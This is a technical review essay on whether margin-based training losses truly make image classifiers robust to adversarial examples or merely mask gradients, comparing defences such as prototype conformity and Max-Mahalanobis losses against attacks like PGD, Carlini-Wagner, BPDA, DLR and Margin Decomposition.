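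These measures usually describe unaltered images, so they don't show how far the features move when an attacker changes the image slightly. Mustafa and colleagues plot an image's features before and after a PGD attack. With ordinary training, the attacked image lands among another class, but with their loss it stays in its own. These plots are more relevant evidence, but they would look the same if PGD had failed to find an adversarial example that exists.

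### Prototype conformity loss

Mustafa and colleagues give each class a prototype $v_k$, a point in feature space that the network learns during training. With $K$ classes and $h_i$ for the features of image $i$, their prototype conformity loss is

$$L_{PC} = \sum_i \Big\{ \|h_i - v_{y_i}\|_2 - \frac{1}{K-1} \sum_{j \neq y_i} \big( \|h_i - v_j\|_2 + \|v_{y_i} - v_j\|_2 \big) \Big\}$$

The first term pulls each image towards its own prototype, the second pushes it away from the other prototypes, and the third pushes the prototypes away from each other. Training adds this loss to cross-entropy at several depths of the network, through small side branches that map the features to fewer dimensions. On CIFAR-10, Mustafa and colleagues trained a 110-layer network with cross-entropy for 200 epochs and then with the combined loss for 300 more.

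The loss has no minimum, because when every image sits exactly on its prototype, the loss is negative, and doubling all the distances between prototypes makes it twice as negative. Training can therefore keep lowering the loss by enlarging the whole feature space, even if the classes are no better separated relative to their spread. A larger distance between prototypes is on its own only weak evidence of better separation.

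The theoretical case rests on what the paper calls the adversarial polytope, the set of all feature vectors that an attacker can reach from an image within the budget:

$$P_\epsilon(x) = \{h(x+\delta) : \|\delta\|_p \leq \epsilon\}$$

Proposition 1 states that reducing the overlap between an image's polytope and those of images from other classes lowers the attacker's success. Proposition 2 guarantees that the classifier is robust within the budget if the closest two samples from different classes are more than $2\lambda$ apart, where $\lambda$ is the greatest distance from the centre of a polytope to the edge of a convex region that encloses it. The geometry is the same as for two balls of radius $\lambda$, which can't touch if their centres are more than $2\lambda$ apart.

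So the guarantee depends on both the separation and $\lambda$. The loss has a term for the separation but none for $\lambda$, and whether we can conclude anything about inputs from the propositions depends on how $\lambda$ changes as the classes move apart.

The reported gains were large. In the CIFAR-10 results below, FGSM and the iterative attacks use an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.03. The basic iterative method repeats small FGSM steps, and the momentum method also carries part of each step's direction into the next.

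| Attack | Cross-entropy | Prototype conformity loss | The same, with PGD adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.80% | 90.45% | 91.89% |
| FGSM | 21.4% | 67.7% | 74.9% |
| Basic iterative method | 0.0% | 32.6% | 46.0% |
| Momentum iterative method | 0.0% | 33.2% | 49.3% |
| PGD | 0.01% | 27.2% | 46.7% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.6% | 37.3% | 51.8% |

The middle column is the most interesting, because that network was trained without adversarial examples and lost almost no clean accuracy. Adversarial training did better, though. Under PGD at a budget of 0.02, this network kept 39.3% accuracy, while one trained by Mądry and colleagues' method kept 48.5%. Combining the two methods gave 58.5%.

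The best evidence for the margin explanation in this paper is an experiment that varied which layers the loss was applied to. Applying it only at the last hidden layer gave 13.56% accuracy under PGD. Adding the layer before it raised accuracy to 20.70%, and adding a third layer raised it to 27.23%. We would expect this increase if separation causes robustness, since applying the loss at more layers should produce more separation through the network. Applying the loss only at the first layer left accuracy at 0.01%, which Mustafa and colleagues attribute to early layers being unable to separate the classes.

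The Carlini-Wagner figure needs more care because it depends heavily on the constant $c$. Mustafa and colleagues ran the attack for 1,000 steps and reported accuracy at particular values of $c$, without stating a limit on distance. In their comparison with other defences, the network trained with their loss alone kept 84.3% accuracy at $c = 0.001$, 63.5% at $c = 0.01$ and 41.1% at $c = 0.1$, though their main results give 37.3% for the last setting. Even the undefended network kept 61.3% at $c = 0.001$, but only 0.6% at $c = 0.1$, so high accuracy at low $c$ is mostly a result of the attack stopping too early.

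In the linear model above, the attack succeeds only if $c \geq 2d/g$. A defence can raise this threshold by increasing the distance $d$, which is the margin explanation, or by reducing the slope $g$. Accuracy at a single $c$ doesn't show which of these happened, and the CIFAR-10 results only go up to $c = 0.1$. PGD at a fixed budget gives clearer evidence of a gain.

### How Mustafa and colleagues tested for masking

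Mustafa and colleagues expected the objection that they had masked the gradients, so they tested for symptoms of masking that earlier work had described and did not find them. Iterative attacks lowered accuracy more than FGSM did. White-box attacks lowered it more than black-box ones. PGD examples made on another network, VGG-19, left 76.4% accuracy, while a direct attack left 27.2%. Accuracy also fell as the perturbation budget grew, reaching zero at a large enough budget.

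A further attack, made with full knowledge of the prototypes, raised the sum of the cross-entropy and the prototype conformity loss, which is the loss the defence uses in training. If cross-entropy gradients alone had blocked the earlier attacks, distances to the prototypes might have given the attacker another way to succeed. Accuracy under PGD fell only from 27.2% to 27.09%, and from 46.7% to 44.75% for the version with PGD adversarial training. The joint attack was tested with FGSM and the three iterative attacks, but not with Carlini-Wagner.

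In a wider transfer test, they made PGD examples on three other networks. The most damaging examples came from Mądry and colleagues' network and reduced accuracy to 71.72%, while a direct attack reduced it to 49.10%. In the 2016 substitute-model experiment, by contrast, transferred examples fooled the network more often than direct ones. The wider test apparently used the version with adversarial training, since its accuracy on the VGG-19 examples, 88.80%, matches the main results for that version. The test therefore supports separation combined with adversarial training more than separation alone.

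Together, these checks make crude masking unlikely. They do less to rule out the possibility that the attacks were too short, because PGD took only ten steps.

### Max-Mahalanobis centre loss

Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, arrive at a similar design from a different starting point. Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues showed in 2018 that learning a robust classifier can require many more samples than learning an accurate one. Pang and colleagues try to meet this need without adding images to CIFAR-10, by making the network pack the features of the existing images more densely. They suggest that a dense region of feature space may contain enough samples locally to train a robust classifier there.

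They blame softmax for sparse features. The softmax depends only on differences between logits, so an image that the network already classifies correctly can lower its loss further by moving outwards, away from the rest of its class. Their Max-Mahalanobis centre loss drops the softmax during training and penalises the squared distance to a fixed point:

$$L_{MMC} = \frac{1}{2}\|h(x) - \mu_y^*\|_2^2$$

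Pang and colleagues compute the centres $\mu_k^*$ before training and never update them. All the centres have the same length, 10 in the main experiments, and their directions maximise the smallest angle between any two. With three classes the centres form an equilateral triangle, and with four a regular tetrahedron. With ten classes and a length of 10, every pair of centres is about 14.9 apart.

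Fixing the centres removes the problem with the prototype conformity loss. With the centres fixed, the loss has a minimum of zero, reached when every image lies on its class centre, and enlarging the feature space beyond that point would only raise it. The fixed centres set the separation between classes directly, so training only has to make each class compact.

The paper also derives the density of the features. Images with the same loss value $\ell$ lie on a sphere of squared radius $2\ell$ around their centre, and the density near such an image is

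$$\text{density} \propto \frac{N_k\, p_k(\ell)}{\ell^{(d-1)/2}}$$

Here $N_k$ is the number of training images in the class, $p_k(\ell)$ is how common the loss value $\ell$ is, and $d$ is the number of features. As the loss falls, the sphere shrinks and the images crowd together. This part is a theorem, but the step from dense features to robustness is an intuition that Pang and colleagues test by experiment.

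On CIFAR-10, their 32-layer network had 92.7% clean accuracy, compared with 92.9% with cross-entropy. Under 50 steps of untargeted PGD at 8/255, its accuracy was 24.8%, compared with 3.6% with cross-entropy. When they replaced the optimal centres with random ones of the same length, accuracy under attack fell to 18.4%, so most of the gain did not depend on the optimal arrangement.

The Carlini-Wagner results are distances, found with nine rounds of search over $c$ and 1,000 steps in each round, which avoids the difficulty with a fixed $c$. The mean $L_2$ distance rose from 0.07 to 0.17 for untargeted attacks and from 0.12 to 0.34 for targeted attacks. If the attack worked equally well on both networks, the boundaries moved to more than twice their original distance. They were still close, since a change of 0.17 spread evenly over the image alters each value by less than one level out of 255.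 Adversarial training with cross-entropy reached 0.63 or 0.68, depending on the type of attack used in training.

It isn't obvious how such a short mean distance fits with 24.8% accuracy at 8/255, a budget that allows an $L_2$ length of up to 1.74. If an image is truly robust at that budget, every adversarial example for it must change at least one value by more than 8/255. If the images that survived PGD are robust in this sense, their Carlini-Wagner perturbations must be either unusually long or concentrated in a few values. The distance for each image, unlike the mean, could show which.

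Pang and colleagues claim that their robustness is reliable even under strong adaptive attacks. They replaced the cross-entropy in PGD with their own training loss, so the attacker pushed features away from the true centre or towards a target centre. For the Carlini-Wagner attack they used the difference between the losses for the nearest wrong class $j$ and the true class $y$. Because all the centres have the same length, this simplifies to

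$$\frac{1}{2}\|h - \mu_j^*\|_2^2 - \frac{1}{2}\|h - \mu_y^*\|_2^2 = h^\top(\mu_y^* - \mu_j^*)$$

which is the logit margin of a linear classifier whose weights are the centres. Their adaptive Carlini-Wagner attack is thus the ordinary one, applied to the natural logits for this network.

Pang and colleagues also ran SPSA, an attack that does not need the model's own gradients because it estimates them from the model's outputs at randomly perturbed images. Its strength depends on how many perturbations it uses for each estimate. Untargeted SPSA left 57.0% accuracy with 128 perturbations, 41.0% with 4,096 and 37.0% with 8,192, while ten steps of white-box PGD left 36.0%. They interpret this as convergence and conclude that masking did not cause their results. SPSA never beat the white-box attack, but accuracy under SPSA was still falling at the last setting, and 50 steps of PGD left much lower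 accuracy.

Their strongest evidence for a real change may be a test without an attacker, in which they added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to the images. The cross-entropy network classified 52.0% correctly and theirs classified 69.3%. Gradient masking can't produce this difference, because random noise does not use gradients. So the loss made predictions more stable in typical directions around an image. But stability under noise does not guarantee stability in the worst direction, which is the one an attacker looks for.

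### A margin between probabilities

Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Probabilistically Compact Loss with Logit Constraints*, object to both designs that images within a class vary too much to form tidy geometric clusters. They ask for a gap between probabilities instead. Their starting point is an observation about attacks on CIFAR-10: as they raised the budget in small steps, most newly fooled images moved into the class that had ranked second on the clean image. Training should therefore widen the gap between the true class and its closest rivals. With $p_k$ for the softmax probabilities, the probabilistically compact loss is

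$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \sum_{j \neq y_i} \max\big(0,\; p_j(x_i) + \xi - p_{y_i}(x_i)\big)$$

With the required gap $\xi$ set to 0.995, a logit margin of about 6 is enough in a two-class network, and the loss is flat beyond that.

A second term penalises large logit margins, which looks odd in a margin-based defence. Li and colleagues use it to keep the slope of the logit margin small, because the slope determines how fast an attacker can reduce the margin. If the margin stays positive under attack, it falls by less than its starting value, so the starting value limits the average slope. But this argument assumes that the network already resists the attack. Also, the distance to the boundary is roughly the margin divided by the slope, so shrinking both by the same factor leaves the distance about the same.

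As evidence that the classes moved apart, the paper reports the average probability gap between the true class and its highest-ranked rival. The gap rose from 0.527 to 0.558 on CIFAR-100, and from 0.131 to 0.231 on Tiny ImageNet, a harder set with 200 classes. The paper's t-SNE plots also show clearer borders between classes. A probability gap, like a logit margin, depends on the scale of the logits.

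The Carlini-Wagner results depended heavily on the number of attack steps. With 100 steps, the defended MNIST network kept 78.0% accuracy and the undefended one 42.2%. With 1,000 steps on the same architecture, these fell to 30.1% and 0.0%. The defended network still did better, but most of its apparent robustness was gone. On CIFAR-10, a different architecture kept only 3.3% accuracy after 1,000 steps.

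Li and colleagues also checked for masking and reported that iterative attacks beat FGSM, that white-box attacks beat black-box ones, and that success approached 100% at large budgets. Their own CIFAR-10 results only partly support this. At a budget of 0.04, PGD did beat FGSM, leaving 27.6% accuracy compared with 53.1%. But at 0.2, more than six times the usual budget, FGSM left 18.7% while 40 steps of the momentum method left 32.4%, little changed from 34.3% at 0.04. The momentum method is the stronger attack, so it should not do worse than FGSM, and a fivefold larger budget should lower accuracy considerably.

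### From particular losses to a general rule

Smith (2019) generalised these results in *A Useful Taxonomy for Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks*, which divides defences into two categories. Defences in the first category improve robustness by making each class's features more compact and separating the classes. Prototype conformity loss is a main example. Defences in the second category, which include adversarial training, improve robustness by removing image features that an attacker can easily exploit, or by training the network to ignore them.

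If Smith is right, the often-reported trade-off between accuracy and robustness is not universal, because compact and separated classes should improve both. Smith also expects losses designed to improve ordinary accuracy, such as the centre loss, to improve robustness, and suggests that batch normalisation harms robustness by limiting the size of the features and hence their separation. Smith offers these as hypotheses and does not test them.

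Pang and colleagues tested the centre loss, which pulls each image towards a learned class centre while cross-entropy keeps the classes apart. It hardly helped. Accuracy under 50 steps of PGD was 4.3%, against 3.6% with cross-entropy alone, and the mean untargeted Carlini-Wagner distance stayed at 0.07. They explain that the centre loss must trade compactness against separation and so achieves neither fully. That may be right, but if so, the rule needs a threshold or some further condition.

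Smith's treatment of defensive distillation is harder to reconcile with the rule. The taxonomy places distillation in the first category because it makes the logits larger, which increases the distance between classes. But the same rescaling made earlier attacks fail, and Carlini and Wagner found almost no correlation between temperature and how far their attack had to move an input. A measure of separation that counts distillation as a success doesn't distinguish a larger input margin from larger logits.

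### Margin claims in 2025 and 2026

Recent defences often use contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar features to paired images and different features to unpaired ones. Ghosh, Kumar and Sur (2025), in *C-LEAD*, pair each image with copies perturbed by PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack. After this training, they freeze the network and fit a linear classifier on its features. The method is mainly meant to reduce the distance an attacker can move the features ($\lambda$ in Mustafa and colleagues' second proposition), whereas the earlier losses were meant to increase the separation.

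Ghosh and colleagues trained a 50-layer network on CIFAR-10 with a contrastive loss and adversarial examples from both Carlini-Wagner and PGD. At a budget of 0.03, accuracy rose from 16.40% to 59.85% under Carlini-Wagner and from 15.59% to 68.67% under PGD. They conclude that the contrastive loss extracts more resilient features, but the experiment can't separate the effect of that loss from the effect of adversarial training in general. Accuracy was also lower under FGSM, at 55.28%, than under PGD. They point out that FGSM was absent from training, which could explain the difference. A weak PGD attack could also explain it. Their undefended network kept 15.59% accuracy under PGD, while Mustafa and colleagues' undefended network kept 0.01% at the same budget.

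Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Your Margin and Boundary*, apply the idea to dataset distillation, which compresses a training set into a few synthetic images per class. (It has nothing to do with defensive distillation.) They define margin more carefully than most of the earlier work. Their robust margin is the lowest logit margin that an attacker can produce within the budget:

$$\underline{m}(x) = \min_{\|\delta\|_p \leq \epsilon} d_{\text{logit}}(x+\delta)$$

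An image is robust exactly when this margin is positive, and rescaling the logits can't change its sign. Computing the margin requires a perfect attack, so the C2R method estimates it with a fast form of PGD, which can only overstate it. C2R trains first on the images with the smallest estimated margins, and uses a contrastive loss to keep each image near its attacked version and away from other classes.

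The paper justifies this order by proving that the largest value of a certain loss depends only on the smallest robust margin in the dataset. But robust accuracy counts how many margins are positive. Raising the smallest margin from $-5$ to $-4$ improves that loss but leaves the accuracy unchanged, so the theorem supports the method less than it seems to.

C2R beat earlier robust distillation methods by 2.8 points on average, and the paper attributes this to wider margins. On CIFAR-100, with ten synthetic images per class and a perturbation budget of 2/255, C2R reached 12.72% under Carlini-Wagner, against 9.37% for ROME, an earlier method. Under AutoAttack the two scored 7.03% and 6.69%, so C2R's lead fell from 3.35 points to 0.34. On CIFAR-10 with one image per class, however, C2R kept a lead of 1.83 points under AutoAttack, so at least some of its gains hold under a stronger attack.

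Some defences try to enlarge the margin after the attack. In *Self-Calibrated Consistency Can Fight Back for Adversarial Robustness in Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2025) defend CLIP, which classifies an image by comparing its features to those of a text description for each class. They define a semantic margin as the image's similarity to the correct description minus its highest similarity to any other. An attack makes this margin negative. Their defence, SCC, adds a second perturbation to the attacked image to move its features towards the likely description and away from the closest competitor. It also averages predictions over slightly altered copies of the image.

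Averaged over 16 datasets, SCC raised accuracy under ten steps of PGD at 1/255 from 2.70% to 51.68%, and lowered clean accuracy by only 1.3 points. The attacker knew the model's weights and gradients but had no access to the defence's operations at test time. The defence could also change the image by up to 4/255, four times the attacker's budget. The result shows that SCC can often repair images made to fool plain CLIP, but it doesn't show that the defended system's boundaries are further away, because nobody searched for them in this test.

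The margin also plays a modest role in the paper's breakdown by component. Without its two new components, the method reduces to an earlier kind of test-time correction and scores 39.18%. Adding only the margin objective raised the score to 39.76%, and adding only the averaging raised it to 48.01%. With both, the score was 51.68%. The margin objective therefore contributed between 0.6 and 3.7 points of a 49-point gain.

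## The case that the gains come from masked gradients

The margin explanation assumes that the Carlini-Wagner attack worked as well on the defended network as on the undefended one. Critics doubt this because the attack follows gradients, as FGSM and PGD do. A defence that masks the gradients can therefore defeat it without moving any class boundary.

The attack's loss function protects it from only one kind of spoiled gradient. Suppose a defence passes each image through a preprocessing step $g$ before the network computes its logits $f$. By the chain rule, the gradient of any loss $\ell$ is

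$$\nabla_x\, \ell\big(f(g(x))\big) = J_g(x)^\top\, \nabla_u\, \ell\big(f(u)\big)\Big|_{u=g(x)}$$

where $J_g$ is the matrix of derivatives of $g$. Using the logits directly keeps a saturated softmax from wiping out the second factor, but it does nothing for the first. If $g$ is flat, like Goodfellow's staircase function, the gradient is zero under every loss. The original Carlini-Wagner attack then has only its distance term to follow, which keeps the image where it started, and the evaluator records a failed attack.

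### Three types of obfuscated gradient

Athalye and colleagues found three ways in which a defence's design can break the gradients.

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, usually because the defence contains a step that has no useful derivative. Thermometer encoding, for example, turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The code stays constant between thresholds and jumps at them. To attack it, Athalye and colleagues computed the network's output with the real encoding but used a smooth ramp in its place for the gradient. They call this backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Each gradient is slightly wrong, but the attack still makes progress over many steps. In its original evaluation, the encoding had reached 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, and 80% with adversarial training. BPDA reduced these to 0% and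 30%. Adversarial training alone kept 47%, so adding the encoding had made the network less robust.

Stochastic gradients come from randomness at test time. One defence randomly resized and padded each image, so a gradient computed for one draw could be a poor guide to the next. An attacker can instead average the gradient over many draws, which reduced the defence's accuracy on ImageNet from 32.8% to zero.

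Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when a defence runs a network many times, feeding each output into the next run. The computation then behaves like an extremely deep network, whose gradient is a product of many factors and can shrink towards zero or grow without limit. PixelDefend, which uses a generative model to replace each image with a more probable one nearby, reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to approximate its gradient and reduced the accuracy to 9%.

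"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defences from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) whose papers claimed white-box robustness without a formal proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The paper's new attacks broke six of these seven completely and one partially, under the threat models chosen in the original papers.

Most of these seven defences have a component that someone reading the code could identify as suspicious. A defence that changes only the training loss has no such component, so the ICLR results are evidence against it only by analogy. A critic of margin-based training needs to identify a kind of failure that training alone can produce and that also affects an attack on the logits.

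### Noise on the logits

Nguyen, Wang and Sinha (2017), in *A Learning and Masking Approach to Secure Learning*, proposed an early defence specifically against the Carlini-Wagner attack. They reasoned that an attack with such small perturbations must depend on the exact position of the class boundary, so they added Gaussian noise with a variance of 1 to the logits. Accuracy under the attack rose from 0.03% to 93.60% on MNIST and from 0% to 77.70% on CIFAR-10, while clean accuracy hardly changed.

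Adding the noise did not change the underlying network, so its decision boundaries stayed the same. The attack's perturbations also had almost the same mean length, 1.49 versus 1.51 on MNIST and 0.17 versus 0.18 on CIFAR-10.

Nguyen and colleagues describe the method as masking the classifier's boundary. The noise does not depend on the image, so it doesn't distort the gradient of any logit. It more likely interferes with how the attack detects success. The Carlini-Wagner attack lowers its constant $c$ whenever the current image fools the network. With noisy logits, an image may fool the network by chance even though the true class would have the highest logit without noise, and the search then ends with a perturbation that is too small. At the next draw of noise, the network usually classifies the image correctly. The difference between two noisy logits has a standard deviation of about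 1.4, so a true class that leads its only serious rival by 2 logits stays ahead about 92% of the time.

The same arithmetic suggests that an attacker could defeat the defence by setting the confidence parameter $\kappa$ to 5 and measuring the lead without noise. The noise should then restore the right label only about once in 5,000 attempts. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that averaged the logits over 5,000 runs, and accuracy on MNIST fell only to 82.07%. But they do not report raising $\kappa$, and without a higher $\kappa$ even a noise-free search stops just past the boundary.

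FGSM reduced the noisy networks' accuracy to 0.74% on MNIST and 4.19% on CIFAR-10, but its perturbations were about ten times longer than Carlini-Wagner's on MNIST and sixty times longer on CIFAR-10. The result would suggest masked gradients if such a crude attack had beaten Carlini-Wagner with perturbations of the same size.

### A loss that ignores the scale of the logits

The margin loss also has a weakness, because it depends on the scale of the logits. If a defender multiplies every logit by $\alpha$, the loss and its gradient are also multiplied by $\alpha$. This doesn't affect PGD with gradient signs until the gradient becomes too small for the computer to represent. For gradient entries of around 0.01, that would require dividing the logits by about $10^{43}$.

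Croce and Hein designed a loss without this weakness. Adding the same constant to every logit, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, never changes which is highest, so neither should change the loss. Taking differences between logits cancels the added constant, and dividing one difference by another cancels the multiplier. The natural numerator is the logit margin. The denominator can't be the gap between the two highest logits, because for a correctly classified image that gap equals the logit margin and the loss would be constant. They used the gap between the highest and third-highest logits, and called the result the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss:

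$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = -\frac{f_y(x) - \max_{j \neq y} f_j(x)}{f_{(1)}(x) - f_{(3)}(x)}$$

Here $f_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th highest logit. If the true class has a logit of 12 and the next two have 4 and 2, the loss is $-8/10 = -0.8$, and multiplying all three logits by 100 doesn't change it. The loss is between $-1$ and 0 when the network classifies the input correctly, and positive when another class has the highest logit.

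In their comparison of losses on 43 models, the margin loss was never more than 5 points better than DLR, but on one model it was 21 points worse. These are some of the CIFAR-10 results, showing the lowest robust accuracy that any of six standard PGD settings reached with each loss:

| Defence | Cross-entropy | Margin loss | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 44.81% | 45.77% | 46.30% |
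| Neural level sets | 78.94% | 40.21% | 44.45% |
| Feature scattering | 57.31% | 48.59% | 46.57% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 62.52% | 57.87% | 46.72% |
| Bilateral adversarial training, first model | 54.96% | 52.56% | 38.23% |
| Bilateral adversarial training, second model | 61.03% | 56.71% | 35.15% |

Logit scale does not seem to explain the large gaps. Cross-entropy failed against the neural level sets defence because of its huge logits, yet the margin loss worked better against that defence than the scale-free loss did.

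The denominator of DLR also depends on the image, so it changes the direction of the gradient as well as its size. For a correctly classified image, let $r$ be the gap between the two highest logits divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest. The loss is then $-r$, and differentiating it gives

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{DLR} = \frac{1}{f_{(1)} - f_{(3)}} \Big[ \nabla_x f_{(2)} - (1-r)\,\nabla_x f_{(1)} - r\,\nabla_x f_{(3)} \Big]$$

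The margin loss gives the true logit, $f_{(1)}$, as much weight as its leading rival. DLR gives it only $1-r$ as much, which is close to zero when the wrong logits are nearly equal. With logits of 10, 1 and 0.9, that relative weight is about 0.01, so DLR barely lowers the true logit and mostly pushes one wrong logit above the others. This would help an attacker if the true logit's gradient pointed in an unhelpful direction.

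### Imbalanced gradients

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Imbalanced Gradients*, found evidence of this problem in several defences. With $f_{\max}$ for the highest wrong logit, the gradient of the margin loss is the sum of two terms:

$$\nabla_x \ell = \nabla_x f_{\max} + \nabla_x(-f_y)$$

Following the first term raises the rival class's score, and following the second lowers the true class's score. The gradients are imbalanced when one term is so much larger than the other that it sets the attack's direction, which is then a poor one.

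Their toy example has a single input $x$ and two classes. The attack starts at $x=0$, where class 1 is correct, and may move up to 2 units either way. Moving right lowers both logits, but lowers $f_1$ faster, so the margin loss $f_2 - f_1$ rises (by 2 per unit if the slopes were 3 and 1). The attack therefore goes right and ends at $+2$, where $f_1$ is still higher than $f_2$. Moving left raises $f_1$ faster than $f_2$ at first, which lowers the margin loss, but close to $-2$, $f_2$ overtakes $f_1$ and the network misclassifies the input. An attack that tried to raise only $f_2$ would have gone left and succeeded.

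Real images have thousands of inputs, and the two terms may conflict on some and agree on others. To measure the conflict, Ma and colleagues take only the inputs on which the terms have opposite signs and divide them by which term is larger. They add up the absolute values of the combined gradient over each group, to get $r_1$ where the rival's term is larger and $r_2$ where the true class's term is larger. The gradient imbalance ratio is

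$$\mathrm{GIR} = \max\left\{\frac{r_1}{r_2}, \frac{r_2}{r_1}\right\}$$

Suppose that for three pixels the rival's term is $(1, -2, 1)$ and the true class's term is $(-3, 1, 2)$. The terms have the same sign on the third pixel, so it doesn't count. The first pixel contributes 2 to $r_2$ and the second contributes 1 to $r_1$, so the ratio is 2.

They then ran 20 steps of PGD on CIFAR-10 models, using either the full margin loss or just one of its terms. On a network with standard adversarial training, the full loss worked better than either term alone, as expected. On four other defences, using only the term that raises the rival's logit fooled the network more often than using the full loss. For one image, the attack could succeed by moving in a direction that raised the true logit.

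Their Margin Decomposition attack uses this. It follows one of the two terms of the margin loss for 20 steps and then the full loss for 80 steps, alternating between the two terms from one restart to the next. Each stage starts with a step size of twice the perturbation budget and gradually reduces it.

Ma and colleagues tested 17 defences based on adversarial training, at a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10. On six of them, Margin Decomposition lowered robust accuracy by more than 2 points compared with the best of four existing untargeted attacks:

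| Defence | Carlini-Wagner ($L_\infty$) | Best existing untargeted attack | Margin Decomposition | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interpolation | 73.12% | 50.85% | 45.07% | 36.46% |
| Feature scattering | 69.56% | 44.89% | 42.16% | 36.65% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 61.50% | 44.73% | 39.39% | 36.61% |
| Sensible adversarial training | 60.68% | 46.32% | 39.91% | 34.19% |
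| JARN-AT1 | 50.15% | 19.36% | 17.32% | 16.55% |
| MMA | 48.10% | 46.39% | 43.82% | 41.51% |

On the first four, measured robust accuracy was at least 24 points higher under the Carlini-Wagner attack than under AutoAttack. These results are the best evidence in this literature that a network can withstand a logit-based attack and still be much less robust than it appears.

Not all of the gap comes from the loss. Croce and Hein reached 57.87% on adversarial interpolation with the ordinary margin loss by taking very large steps, and Margin Decomposition also takes large steps. For JARN-AT1, which trains a network's input gradients to resemble natural images, the gap probably comes from a weak attack. Output Diversified Initialization, an attack that uses the same margin loss after a more varied start, left only 19.73% accuracy there, so the loss did not prevent a strong attack. The comparison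 of single terms is clearer evidence of imbalance because it changed only the loss.

MMA is the least certain of the six because the paper's tables are inconsistent about which clean accuracy belongs to MMA and which to Dynamic, a defence whose accuracy fell by 1.96 points, just under the threshold. If the two rows are swapped, Dynamic belongs on the list instead. MMA tries to enlarge the input margin directly. Ma and colleagues suggest that repeatedly pushing back the nearest boundary leaves all the other classes about equally far away, which evens out their logits. If so, the same training could both enlarge the margin and unbalance the gradients.

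More computation did not make PGD much stronger. Against adversarial interpolation, 100 restarts of 400-step PGD left 70.70% accuracy on a sample of 1,000 images, compared with 72.48% for ordinary PGD. The four most affected models also lacked the usual symptoms of obfuscated gradients. PGD beat FGSM, attacks with no limit on perturbation size always succeeded, and adversarial examples made on other networks were less effective than direct attacks. For images on which PGD had failed, 100,000 random perturbations per image produced no adversarial examples.

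SPSA also seemed to rule out gradient masking in these defences. It fooled the adversarial interpolation model on 24.8% of images, slightly fewer than PGD. But when Ma and colleagues ran SPSA with their two-stage loss, its success rate rose to 40.3%. SPSA doesn't use the network's gradients, so faulty gradients can't explain the lower rate. The more likely cause is the shape of the margin loss, which can make even an accurate gradient point in the wrong direction.

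### Label smoothing

Three of the affected defences (feature scattering, adversarial interpolation and bilateral adversarial training) use label smoothing. Ordinary training sets the target probability of the true class to 1. Label smoothing sets it somewhat lower and divides the remainder evenly among the other classes. Ma and colleagues argue that this makes the wrong logits nearly equal and less sensitive to changes in the image, so their gradients shrink and the true logit's gradient dominates the gradient of the loss.

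Feature scattering trains on images perturbed to change their features in a hidden layer, while adversarial interpolation perturbs both images and labels. Their original papers reported robust accuracies of 60.6% and 68.7%, respectively. Using AutoAttack, Croce and Hein measured 36.64% and 36.45%, lower than the 44.04% they measured for Mądry and colleagues' earlier adversarial training.

Each of these defences differs from standard adversarial training in several ways, so their results can't isolate the effect of label smoothing. Ma and colleagues therefore trained the same architecture with and without it:

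| Training | FGSM | PGD | Margin Decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26.41% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Ordinary, with label smoothing | 48.09% | 10.86% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial | 56.88% | 45.32% | 44.70% |
| Adversarial, with label smoothing | 59.10% | 51.15% | 44.54% |

Label smoothing raised accuracy under PGD by 6 to 11 points but gave no benefit under the stronger attack. It also increased the imbalance ratio, especially in ordinary training. This fits the masking explanation, since a small change to the training labels, with no rounding or random component, produced an apparent gain in robustness. But the PGD attack used cross-entropy, so the experiment doesn't directly measure how much label smoothing helps against the Carlini-Wagner attack.

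The effect also fits the gradient of the DLR loss, which gives the true logit little weight when the wrong logits are nearly equal. The DLR loss's three largest advantages over the margin loss in the table above are all on models trained with label smoothing. This weighting could explain those gaps better than the scale of the logits does, though neither Croce and Hein nor Ma and colleagues tested it.

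### Masking without a defence

Gradient masking can also occur without a deliberate defence, as Lee and Chandrakasan (2020) found in conventionally trained classifiers in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*. Large weights inflate the logit margin, which brings the cross-entropy loss and its gradient close to zero. They corrected for this by aiming the attack at the second most likely class, where the loss is large. On one small CIFAR-10 network, this lowered accuracy at a budget of 4/255 from 28.66% to 9.93% under FGSM and from 6.26% to 0.10% under PGD. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, reduced the problem in another of their networks.

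*Busting the Paper Ballot* describes a more extreme case, in networks trained to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot, an easy task with only two classes. For a ResNet-20, the gradient at the first PGD step was exactly zero on all 500 filled bubbles and all 500 blank ones, because the network gave the correct class a probability of exactly 1, which makes the cross-entropy gradient vanish.

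The study traces this to limited numerical precision. All previous examples known to its authors came from defences, but Lee and Chandrakasan had reported a similar effect in undefended networks five years earlier.

Both studies show how easily masking arises, but neither shows the Carlini-Wagner attack failing. The ballot study overcame the problem with a two-class version of DLR that does not divide by a third logit. The paper likens this version to Carlini and Wagner's loss.

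Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, found gradient masking that changing the loss did not remove. They placed a denoising network in front of an ordinary classifier and trained only the denoiser on adversarial examples, at a very low learning rate and for at most one epoch. The denoiser is fully differentiable and has a skip connection, which carries the image directly past its layers and normally helps gradients flow.

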